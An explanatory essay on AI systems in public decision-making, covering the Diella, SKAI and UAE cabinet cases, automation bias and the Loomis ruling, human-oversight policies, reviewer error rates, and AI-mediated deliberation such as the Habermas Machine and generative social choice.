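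Withdrawing the mandate is realistic only if the district has another way to share out the water. The fallback could be a fixed weekly timetable that two members of staff can run by hand, with the meter data kept on computers the district owns. Staff would need to practise, perhaps by using the timetable for two weeks every summer. Suppose the machine saves 2 million cubic metres over a 25-week season compared with the timetable, or 80,000 a week. Two weeks of practice would then use an extra 160,000 cubic metres, less than 0.4 per cent of the farms' water. If the staff could not manage two weeks in a mild June, the council would know that it could not dismiss the system in a drought.

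The council also needs expertise independent of the system and its supplier. The hydrologist should keep separate gauges and record a forecast before seeing the machine's. The farmers should have some public money to hire their own expert, since the hydrologist works for the council they may be challenging. A second AI system from another company could help find errors, but someone would still have to work out which system was right when their results differed. These experts must be able to tell whether the wetland got its water, whether the losses fell where the council intended, and whether the timetable would have done as well, but they don't have to plan the season as well as the machine does.

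This independent check needs regular testing too. Each year before the renewal vote, the hydrologist could assess the season from the district's own gauges without using the machine's reports. If the hydrologist could no longer do this, the council should narrow the mandate to decisions it could still check, even if every season so far had seemed to go well.

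## Advisory roles and how advice becomes the decision

When a council has no time or means to check a machine's advice, that advice may leave it little more choice than an order would. The role of adviser looks safer than this because the council hands over no power that it would later have to take back.

### What makes a recommendation advice

A recommendation is advice only if the people who receive it can understand it, compare it with alternatives and reject it without serious consequences. The river district's council members understand the machine's recommended split if they know roughly which forecast and priorities produced it, including that the wetland's minimum was treated as fixed. They can compare it if someone has worked out at least one other plan and its drawbacks. They can reject it if doing so takes the hydrologist a few days' work. If rejecting it means opening the sluices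 three weeks late, or losing drought aid that the state pays only to districts that use the approved model, the council is formally free to refuse but not free in practice.

These conditions depend on the recipient as much as on the software. A village with no hydrologists may have little practical choice but to follow a forecast that a ministry with forty hydrologists could treat as advice.

### Four ways that advice hardens

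Advice most often becomes the decision because people lack the time to check it. Suppose a benefits officer gets 60 recommendations from an AI system in a seven-hour day, and a proper check takes 20 minutes. The officer can check at most 21, so the other 39 take effect unchecked, however conscientious the officer is.

From 2014, job centres in Poland used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a person's profile, but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions. The group put this down to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the process was objective. The government abandoned the system in 2019.

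Fear of blame can make officials follow a recommendation they think is wrong. They can blame the machine for a mistake they made by following it, but not for one they made by overriding it. Suppose a mistake brings 1 unit of blame for following and 4 for overriding, and let p be the official's estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong. The expected blame is p for following and 4 × (1 − p) for overriding. Overriding carries less expected blame only when p is above 0.8, so an official who wants to avoid blame will follow the recommendation even when 75 per cent sure that it is wrong.

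Staff who rely on AI advice can also lose the skill they need to disagree with it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in workload or in the mix of patients may explain part of the drop. Still, the drop appeared among experienced doctors within a few months.

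The last cause is the lack of a second source. A council with only one forecast can dislike the recommendation but has nothing to put in its place. The machine has even more influence if it also draws up the list of options. If all three plans on the list cut the farms by more than a quarter, the council votes only on which deep cut to make, because the machine left smaller cuts off the list.

The pressures to follow an AI system's advice reinforce one another. A council that has followed the system's good recommendations for ten years has less reason to pay a hydrologist. Without the hydrologist, nobody can prepare an alternative, checking the recommendations takes longer, and a member who votes against the system has no expert to share the blame with.

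### Diella, Albania's AI minister

Albania's national information agency, AKSHI, launched Diella in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the website where residents apply for public documents. That September, the prime minister, Edi Rama, promoted it to "minister". It would oversee the awarding of government contracts as a step against corruption, according to Reuters' *Albanian actor sues government for using her image as "AI minister"* (2026). Rama promised tenders completely free of corruption. Within days, Diella's avatar gave a speech in parliament that included the line "I am not here to replace people, but to help them", as AFP's *The woman fighting to reclaim her face from Albania's 'AI minister'* (2026) reports.

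The promise describes a decision-maker that chooses who wins a tender, while the speech describes an adviser that helps officials.

In law, Diella is neither a minister nor a ministry. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged this, arguing that the government had invented a ministerial structure and given it powers with no basis in the constitution. The Constitutional Court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). The court found that the challengers lacked standing and that the disputed provisions were not normative, meaning they laid down no rule it could review. Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për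 ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the provisions also created no new ministry.

The government won, but the ruling leaves Diella with very little authority. The court stressed that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, responsibility or accountability. It upheld the decrees largely because they changed nothing in law. If Diella picked the winner of a tender, an official with the power to award it would still have to do so and answer for the decision.

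Diella works as an assistant on e-Albania, but there seems to be no public record of a tender that it has awarded, blocked or even scored. Figures like those Brazil's audit agency publishes for ALICE would show whether Diella checks contracts at all.

Critics think the title had another purpose, and *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella* (Sula, 2026) calls the system a smokescreen for a scheme to divert public money. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, reported that the agency that created Diella was under investigation for rigged tenders, according to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*. The investigation doesn't prove that the agency rigged tenders or that anyone used Diella to do so. It does show a weakness in the original promise, because if software chose the winners, anyone who wanted to buy a contract would have to bribe the people who configure the software,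 and they are fewer than the procurement officers.

Diella's avatar has the face and voice of an actor, Anila Bisha, who says she never agreed to this use. According to her account in Himara.gr's *Albania's AI Minister in court for impersonation*, her contract with a company called Aleat ran until the end of 2025 and covered only the assistant on e-Albania. In February 2026 she asked the Administrative Court in Tirana to order the government to stop using her image, and her representatives planned a separate claim for damages (Associated Press, 2026). The government considers her claim unfounded, according to Vox News' *The government reacts after actress Anila Bisha requested the suspension of "Diella"* (2026). The case was before the court in late February, and no judgment seems to have become public since. A ruling for Bisha would not settle the question of machine ministers, because the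 government could give Diella another face.

### A board member in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further on paper and gave an AI system a vote. The fund manages about $96 billion of state assets, including the national railway. The government, the fund's only shareholder, elected SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the board of directors on 26 September 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as an independent member "with voting rights". SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model and analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008.

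Under Kazakh company law, only a natural person may be a director. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, notes that the special law on the fund settles who elects its directors but doesn't lift this requirement. Directors also may not delegate their work, but people have to upload SKAI's documents, configure it for meetings and sign its absentee ballots, which a court might regard as delegation. Ospanov, a lawyer, advises investors to seek written assurance of compensation in case a court annuls a decision in which SKAI took part.

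SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held after its election in 2025, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. The board met in person only five times that year and otherwise voted by absentee ballot. At least one of SKAI's six meetings was therefore held by absentee ballot, and a person presumably submitted SKAI's vote.

A single vote also has little influence. The board decides by simple majority, and in 2026 it had seven human members besides SKAI. If everyone votes, SKAI can affect the result only when the other seven split four to three. Its analysis could matter much more if directors read it before they make up their minds. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that people will set SKAI's prompts and that outsiders will never learn the wording. Whoever writes the prompts may influence the board more than SKAI's vote does.

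A later draft prospectus for the state railway, in its chapter *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* (2026), describes SKAI more modestly than the launch did, as an additional member "on a pilot basis". SKAI was still on the fund's list of directors after the membership changed in April 2026. On 1 December the government replaced the fund's chief executive, who had called SKAI's appointment a "quantum leap", and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev criticised the fund's boards of directors as ineffective. Kemelova (2026), in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, reports that officials have one month to draw up a reform package. The board drew this criticism after a year with an AI director, and SKAI may or may not keep its seat after the reforms.

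### A cabinet adviser in the Emirates

In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026 (The National, *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, 2025). The UAE never promised the system a vote. The system would also advise the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System*.

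In September 2026 the UAE government launched a "Cabinet AI Adviser" (Al Amir, 2026, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*). It is unclear whether this is the system promised for January under a new name. It is meant to support decisions and speed up the study of projects (TAG 91.1, *UAE Cabinet adopts AI Advisor System to support decision-making*). Two weeks later Abu Dhabi's Executive Council held its first meeting with an AI platform. In November the federal cabinet approved another platform, FedAI, which *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (The National, 2026) links to the aim of having the world's fastest government.

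Speed is a reasonable aim for issuing permits, but it leaves ministers less time to weigh advice. A minister with ten minutes to consider a project probably can't ask for another opinion, as one with a day could. Residents of the Emirates also can't vote the cabinet out, so they depend entirely on ministers to reject bad advice.

| System | Announced role | Limit on its power | Documented activity | Status in late 2026 |
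|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diella (Albania) | Keep corruption out of public tenders | AI cannot hold or transfer public powers | Assistant on e-Albania, speech to parliament | Decrees in force |
| SKAI (Kazakhstan) | Independent director with a vote | One vote among eight, and the law admits only natural persons | Took part in six of seven board meetings in 2025 | Pilot, at a fund facing reform |
| Cabinet adviser (UAE) | Advisory member of the cabinet | No vote | Launched in September 2026 | Wider FedAI platform approved |

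The system with the grandest title has the least visible role in decisions. The Emirati system has no vote but may well have the most influence. People outside the cabinet can't tell without knowing how often ministers changed or rejected its recommendations.

### The Loomis rule

Courts in the United States faced the problem of advice becoming the decision before governments had AI ministers. In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. The program rated Loomis a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison.

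Loomis appealed, partly because the company kept its formula secret and he could not challenge it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence but limited the use of risk scores. A judge may consider a score, but may not let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain scores must also include warnings for the judge, among them that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that some studies suggest they may rate minority offenders as high-risk too often.

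The rule makes the right distinction, but it is hard to enforce. The sentencing judge said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the higher court accepted this. That may have been true, but people are poor at knowing what they would have decided without a number they have already seen, and a judge who wants to follow a score can nearly always find other reasons for the same sentence. The warnings don't help much, since they call for caution without specifying how far to discount the score. A better test would be for the judge to write down a provisional sentence before seeing the score, then explain any change.

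### What happens when people get algorithmic advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Experiments have produced mixed evidence on whether officials have this bias, though critics of systems like COMPAS often assume they do.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants made a decision about teachers' jobs and were given a prediction of performance that other evidence contradicted. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments, though they might have relied too heavily on both.

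In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this selective adherence. A human reviewer can therefore add bias to a system by accepting harsh recommendations about one group and questioning them for another. The third experiment, with civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert, in which case the effect could fade over time.

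Evidence from real decisions is mixed too. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether a judge saw a risk score before setting bail. The scores did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and the algorithm alone would generally have done worse than the judge. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania where a faulty computer system had displayed some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it sometimes required a supervisor's approval. They could do this because they also had information from the caller and the family's records.

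Language models make checking harder in one respect, because they can give a fluent argument for a wrong answer. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave management consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. About 84 per cent of the consultants who worked without the model found the right answer, compared with about 70 per cent of those who used it without training and 60 per cent of those who first had some training in how to use it.

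Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, advice from a language model and planted errors in the advice to some of them. Doctors who saw wrong advice in three of six cases scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for those whose advice was always right. Some of that gap comes from missing good advice rather than believing bad advice, but the study can't separate the two effects because no group worked without the model.

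A randomised experiment in Los Angeles tested how a chatbot's suggestions affected nonprofit caseworkers' answers to difficult questions about who qualifies for food assistance. Without help, the caseworkers got 49 per cent right. A chatbot that was almost always right raised this by 27 percentage points, but they still scored well below what they would have achieved by copying every answer. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about two thirds on the questions that caseworkers found easiest on their own.

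People can trust a system too much on one decision and too little on the next. Having information the system lacks helps them judge when to follow it, as it did for the hotline staff. As models improve, following their advice becomes a better choice on average, and people are more tempted to stop looking for the cases where it is wrong.

### Green's critique of human oversight

Many governments respond to the risks of algorithms by requiring a human to make or review the final decision. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies. Some forbid solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them rely on people to tell good recommendations from bad ones, which research shows people do badly.

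Policies that require a person to have the last word may also do harm. An agency can cite the requirement to defend a doubtful program, which makes it easier to adopt systems that would otherwise look unacceptable. That person is also easy to blame when something goes wrong.

Green wants agencies to show in advance that an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and to provide evidence that their proposed form of human review works. The public would then examine this case and approve or reject it before the agency uses the system. These requirements would be hard for small public bodies to meet. A town that wants a program to sort complaints about potholes can't run a trial first, and probably doesn't need to. The requirements are fair for decisions about prison sentences and benefits, because an agency that relies on human review to make a system safe should know whether the review works.

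The hotline study is the best counterexample to Green's pessimism, because it suggests that review can work when staff know the case and the computer's error is large enough to notice. This also fits Green's demand for evidence, since nobody would have known it without a study.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners worried that a soldier who merely approved a computer's targets would count as in control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase precisely by two conditions.

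Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people it is supposed to serve, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the river district's council wants the hospital to get water first, the system's plans should change when the hospital needs more. A system that maximises crop revenue, and supplies the hospital only because the two goals have not yet conflicted, fails this condition even when its plans look perfect.

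Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. A clerk who approves 60 plans a day without ever having learned when the system's forecasts are unreliable does not meet this requirement. Neither does an engineer who understands the forecasts but thinks the council alone is responsible for how they are used.

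On this account, a human signature is neither necessary nor sufficient for human control. A steel stop keeps the wetland's sluice from closing completely. It meets both conditions without supervision, because it tracks the council's reasons and the engineer who fitted it knows what it is for. When a council approves every plan in four minutes, there is a human in the loop, but both conditions may still go unmet.

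The theory does not specify whose reasons count. The farmers' reasons conflict with the conservationists', and a machine cannot follow both. A supplier's chief designer whom the residents did not choose and cannot dismiss could also satisfy tracing. Control by some human is therefore a weaker standard than democratic control, which also requires that the reasons come from a process in which the residents take part.

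### A reviewer who adds errors

Suppose the river district's machine makes 100 recommendations about pumping permits, and 8 are wrong. A reviewer reads them all, corrects 2 of the wrong ones and overturns 3 that were right. Six of the original errors remain and the reviewer has added 3, so the district makes 9 wrong decisions instead of the 8 it would have made without review.

From outside, this reviewer looks diligent. Five overrides in 100 suggest that someone is reading the files and willing to disagree.

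Whether a reviewer helps depends on how often the machine is wrong. This one catches a quarter of the errors (2 of 8) and overturns about 3.3 per cent of the good recommendations (3 of 92). If those rates stay the same, the results for machines of different quality are:

| Wrong recommendations out of 100 | Errors corrected | Good recommendations overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
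| 20 | 5 | 2.6 | 17.6 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

The review helps only if the machine is wrong more than about 11.5 per cent of the time, so it could start to do more harm than good if a council buys a more accurate machine and keeps the same reviewer. Reviewers may also do worse than the table suggests, because people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people looking for a target in cluttered images missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did.

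Counting errors is not enough if some matter more than others. If the two corrected recommendations would have drained the hospital's well, and overturning the other three only delayed a permit by a week, the reviewer did more good than harm. The council might then ask the reviewer to check only recommendations that could do serious harm, which would leave more time for each.

To find any of this out, the district has to know which recommendations were wrong, and ordinary records don't show that. One method is to plant errors. Airports do this with baggage screeners, using software to insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The district could mix recommendations it knows to be wrong into the reviewer's pile, and stop any the reviewer approves before they affect a farm. It would also have to include some difficult ones it knows to be right, because otherwise a reviewer could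 score perfectly by rejecting everything.

The test needs a fair number of cases. If the reviewer catches 2 of 8 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 65 per cent. With 25 caught out of 100, the range narrows to about 17 to 35 per cent.

Override records supply the rest, if the district designs them well. The reviewer should record a provisional decision before seeing the machine's recommendation, then the final decision, the reason for any difference and the time spent. An outside expert who re-examined the five overrides would find that three made things worse. But the override log doesn't include the six errors the reviewer accepted, so the expert also has to check some accepted recommendations. A random sample of 20 of the 95 accepted recommendations would include at least one of the six errors about 77 per cent of the time.

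The provisional decisions may be the most useful part. If they match the machine's recommendations in most cases, the reviewer agrees with the machine. If they often differ and the reviewer nearly always switches to the machine's answer, even when that answer is a planted error, the machine is making the decisions.

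## AI support for public deliberation

Diella, SKAI and COMPAS assist people who already hold office. AI mediation happens earlier, while members of the public are still working out what they want. Whether mediation helps depends on what deliberation is supposed to produce.

Organisers usually hope that participants will reach considered judgments. *From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these judgments, which people reach by exchanging reasons and learning from one another, with raw preferences. After two evenings with the hydrologist, a farmer in the river district might still oppose every cut, but would know the water level at which the wetland dries out.

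Another aim is mutual understanding, which does not require agreement. The political theorists Simon Niemeyer and John Dryzek use the term "meta-consensus" for a shared view of what a dispute is about. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) lists three types: agreement on which values are legitimate, which beliefs are credible and which options are available. Farmers and conservationists could agree that harvests and marsh birds both matter, that the wetland needs 14 million cubic metres of water, and that the council has only three workable plans. They could still vote for different plans, but each side would understand the other's reasons.

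Organisers also want losers' consent, where people who don't get the outcome they wanted still accept the decision as fair. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) cites earlier research which found that people accept unfavourable outcomes more readily when they believe the process was fair and inclusive.

### Which parts a machine can assist

Good deliberation takes time, trained staff and somewhere to meet. Citizens' assemblies, which bring together residents selected by lot, usually have 50 to 200 members. Public comment periods reach far more people, but most commenters state a view and never respond to anyone else's.

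Enríquez and colleagues think language models can prompt people to reflect before they post, summarise thousands of contributions, and moderate a discussion so that it stays civil and a few people don't dominate it, all at a low cost per extra participant. They argue that none of this requires the AI to reach conclusions on anyone's behalf. That is true of a prompt to reflect but less true of a summary, and they acknowledge that models' summaries often under-represent minority views.

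AI assistance can improve a political conversation without changing anyone's position. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in which one person in a divisive online conversation had an assistant that suggested changes to their messages, which they could accept, edit or ignore. That person's partner reported a better conversation, and both sides became more willing to let opponents argue their views in public. Their policy positions stayed the same, so an evaluation that measured only opinion change would have missed these benefits.

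Software is less useful for some of the things organisers find hardest. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) reports on five workshops with 35 people from campaign groups and civic organisations. Participants kept returning to four problems: how to include under-represented people, build a shared understanding, show how a process led to its result, and make it work at scale alongside existing tools. A good summary helps with shared understanding and scale, but it doesn't help to include people who never heard about the meeting, such as some night-shift workers.

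### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, developed at Google DeepMind. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. It used two versions of Chinchilla, a language model that newer models have long since overtaken, and worked as follows:

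1. About five participants each spent five minutes writing an opinion in private on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average opinion was 65 words long.
2. The first model drafted many candidate "group statements" from these opinions.
3. The second model predicted how each participant would rank the candidates, based on what that person had written.
4. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings, with equal weight for each participant, to select the statements that participants would see.
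5. Participants ranked these statements themselves, and each wrote a private critique of the winner.
6. The system used the critiques to draft revised statements. Participants ranked these too, then chose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

The voting rule in the fourth step has to work even when the model writes nearly identical drafts. Suppose three of five participants want to protect the farms, and the model writes three nearly identical drafts that would do so. If each of those participants ranks a different draft first, a rival draft that only two people support wins a simple count of first choices. The researchers chose a rule under which near-copies do not split the vote.

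Participants never spoke to one another directly. Instead, the system went back and forth between them. This protects shy people from loud ones, but it also prevents participants from asking each other what they meant.

### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. The researchers recruited most of them through an online research platform and selected only 200 to match the population, although *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes all of them as a representative sample.

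To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were usually longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length.

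That is a modest win over amateur mediators, in a comparison without a critique round. A separate group of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The machine's clearest advantage was speed, since it wrote a statement in seconds and the human mediators needed several minutes.

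Group members' views also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group on the smaller side of an issue from the percentage on the larger side, so a four-to-one split scored 60. This score rose by about eight points on average after AI mediation but did not change among 372 other participants who only read and rated one another's opinions. However, views converged similarly in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement, so the effect may come from mediation in general rather than from the AI in particular.

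A mediator that aims for wide approval might ignore dissenters. The researchers estimated how much each side's opinions shaped the text. On average, 29 per cent of a group was in the minority, and the minority's opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements, rising to 36 per cent after the critiques. People's views still moved more often towards the majority, which grew in roughly 30 per cent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

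In spring 2023, the 200 representative participants joined an online citizens' assembly with three one-hour sessions. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and the share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements had caused the shifts, though a test on so few groups could have missed a small bias. Participants heard no expert testimony, so no one checked the facts behind their changes of view.

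The system could not check facts or keep people on topic, and if participants were misinformed, its statement could repeat their errors. The researchers never tested groups larger than five. A current model could process thousands of opinions at once, but a statement that 5,000 people will endorse may have much less substance than one written for five.

### A list of statements with a guarantee

In some disputes, no single statement represents everyone well. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a short list of statements that together represent the range of opinion. The title refers to social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, which normally assumes that the options are fixed in advance. A language model can instead write new options and predict how people would rate them.

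Suppose the river district wants five statements to represent 100 residents, with each statement representing 20 people. The method is guaranteed not to ignore any group of 20 or more who share a view. A group counts as ignored if all its members would rate some possible statement at, say, 8 out of 10 or higher, but the method assigns every one of them to a statement they rate below 8. The guarantee also holds for any other rating in place of 8. The researchers call this property balanced justified representation.

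The method builds the list one statement at a time. It asks the model for the statement whose 20th-highest rating would be greatest, assigns that statement to the 20 people who like it most, and sets those people aside. It then repeats these steps with the remaining 80, and so on until it has five statements.

A proof by contradiction shows why this works. Suppose the method ignored 20 conservationists who would all have rated some statement at 8 or more, meaning that it gave each of them a statement they rated below 8. When the first of them received a statement, all 20 were still waiting, so a statement with 20 ratings of at least 8 was available. The method picks the statement with the highest 20th-best rating, so everyone it assigned in that round, including this conservationist, must have rated their statement at 8 or more. This contradicts the supposition, so the method cannot have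 ignored the group.

Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy, where a single consensus statement would probably be impossible or empty. They produced five statements from the opinions of 100 US residents, then assigned each of another 100 residents to one of the statements. Of this second group, 84 said their statement represented them "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

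*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls this the only method so far with a provable guarantee of representation. But the proof assumes that the model predicts everyone's ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), proves a weaker guarantee for imperfect models. If predicted ratings are wrong by up to β, and the model's drafts fall short of the best by up to δ, a group's representation can fall short by up to 2β + δ, and groups may have to be larger to qualify. For example, if β is a quarter of a point and δ is half a point, the shortfall could be one point out of 10.

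Even with a perfect model, the guarantee does not cover a group of 15. If the district asked for ten statements, the guarantee would cover groups of 10, but residents would have more to read. Whoever sets the length of the list therefore decides how small a minority the guarantee can cover.

### Seventy residents against thirty

A council that needs a single statement also needs a rule for choosing it. Suppose 70 of the 100 residents live in the city and 30 are farmers, and an AI mediator has drafted two statements about the drought:

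| Statement | City residents who approve (of 70) | Farmers who approve (of 30) | Total approval | Approval in the less satisfied group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68 (97%) | 4 (13%) | 72 | 13% |
| B | 45 (64%) | 20 (67%) | 65 | 64% |

A wins by seven approvals if the rule is highest total approval, but B wins easily if the rule is highest approval in the less satisfied group. Choosing B over A loses the approval of 23 city residents and gains that of 16 farmers.

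Better software cannot show which rule is right. The first counts every resident equally, but calling A common ground is odd when 26 of 30 farmers reject it. The second prevents the city from outvoting the farmers, but it can give a tiny group great power. With groups of 97 and 3, a statement approved by 95 of the larger group and none of the smaller would lose to one approved by 40 of the larger and 2 of the smaller.

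The result under the second rule also depends on who defines the groups. Suppose the council instead divides the same 100 people into 50 on the east bank and 50 on the west. Statement A might then have 36 supporters on each bank, while B has 33 on one and 32 on the other. A would win under both rules, although nobody has changed their mind.

The rule is therefore a political choice, even when it is a default setting in the supplier's software. The council should set the rule and the groups in public before anyone sees the drafts, because once they have seen them, each side will know which rule favours it.

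### An experiment on losers' consent

Some residents will lose whichever statement wins. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI tools could make losing easier to accept. They had 181 people in the United States vote on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for domestic workers. Every participant then saw all three decisions go against them.

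About half of the experiment's participants first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half used an interactive chart that arranged interviewees by their support for the proposal, as predicted by an AI model. Users had to open three profiles from different parts of the chart, where they could hear the people describe their experiences in their own voices. The four resulting groups, each with 42 to 48 people, had the interview, the chart, both or neither.

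Among people who had not done the interview, the chart raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. A standard deviation measures how widely participants' answers vary, and effects of this size are large. The chart also made participants see others as more rational and more worthy of respect. The evidence that it made people more willing to abide by the decision was weaker. The estimated effect was 0.34 standard deviations, with a margin of error that almost reached zero.

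The interview made people feel more heard but had little effect on most other measures. It also seemed to weaken the chart's benefits. Among people who did the interview, the chart raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants had invested more in the process and so reacted more strongly when they lost.

The chart did not clearly make people more curious about the others or more willing to talk to them. Participants who used it said their views had shifted a little, but their support for the policies did not measurably change. One told the researchers, "I don't feel any connection to a stranger just by hearing a story".

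The researchers also fixed the results so that every participant lost. They showed each person a selection of real profiles that made the chart appear to show a majority on the other side. This is a reasonable way to study losing, but it means the chart increased people's trust in a false result. A government could use the same tool to win acceptance for a decision it had already made, so higher perceived legitimacy is not evidence that a process was fair. Residents would also need a count that someone outside the government could check.

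### The AI penalty

AI mediation can help only people who agree to take part. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 1,850 German adults in February 2025. Each person read descriptions of six tasks, such as summarising arguments, checking facts and recruiting a balanced group, with three randomly assigned to an AI and three to a human.

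People were less interested in taking part when an AI did the task, and they expected lower-quality deliberation. The researchers call this the AI penalty. It was smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI or tended to attribute human traits to it, and larger among people who saw more risks.

This seems to conflict with the Habermas Machine results, because participants in those experiments knew that an algorithm wrote the statements and still liked them. But those participants had already agreed to take part, while the Germans judged a description without seeing any AI output. Some of the Germans might have changed their minds after trying it.

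The penalty could still distort who attends. Suppose the district invites 1,000 residents, half of whom distrust AI. If 6 per cent of those who distrust AI accept and 10 per cent of the others do, 30 of the 80 people at the meeting would distrust AI, or 37.5 per cent instead of 50. Quotas for age or education might not correct this, because Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that the divide does not follow the usual social differences. Organisers could ask about attitudes to AI when they recruit, or offer some groups a human mediator.

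### Agreed text and actual agreement

People can endorse the same text without agreeing with one another. In a river district, almost everyone would vote for the statement "Farms and wetland both deserve a fair share of the water", but it wouldn't help the council decide how to divide the water. Training a system to maximise endorsement could favour vague statements like this.

The Habermas Machine's results give the objection some support. In about two thirds of rounds, participants said the group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did, but in 60 per cent of rounds they reported no change of view. The statements probably helped many participants express what they already thought rather than persuading them to think differently.

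Some critics think the goal itself is wrong. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's points that Habermas did not argue for steering deliberation towards consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Palomo Hernández argues that the training data, the target and the method of aggregation all build in a view of what deliberation is for. The choice between statements A and B shows that this is true at least of the method of aggregation. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. It is hard to support those relationships with a system that keeps participants apart.

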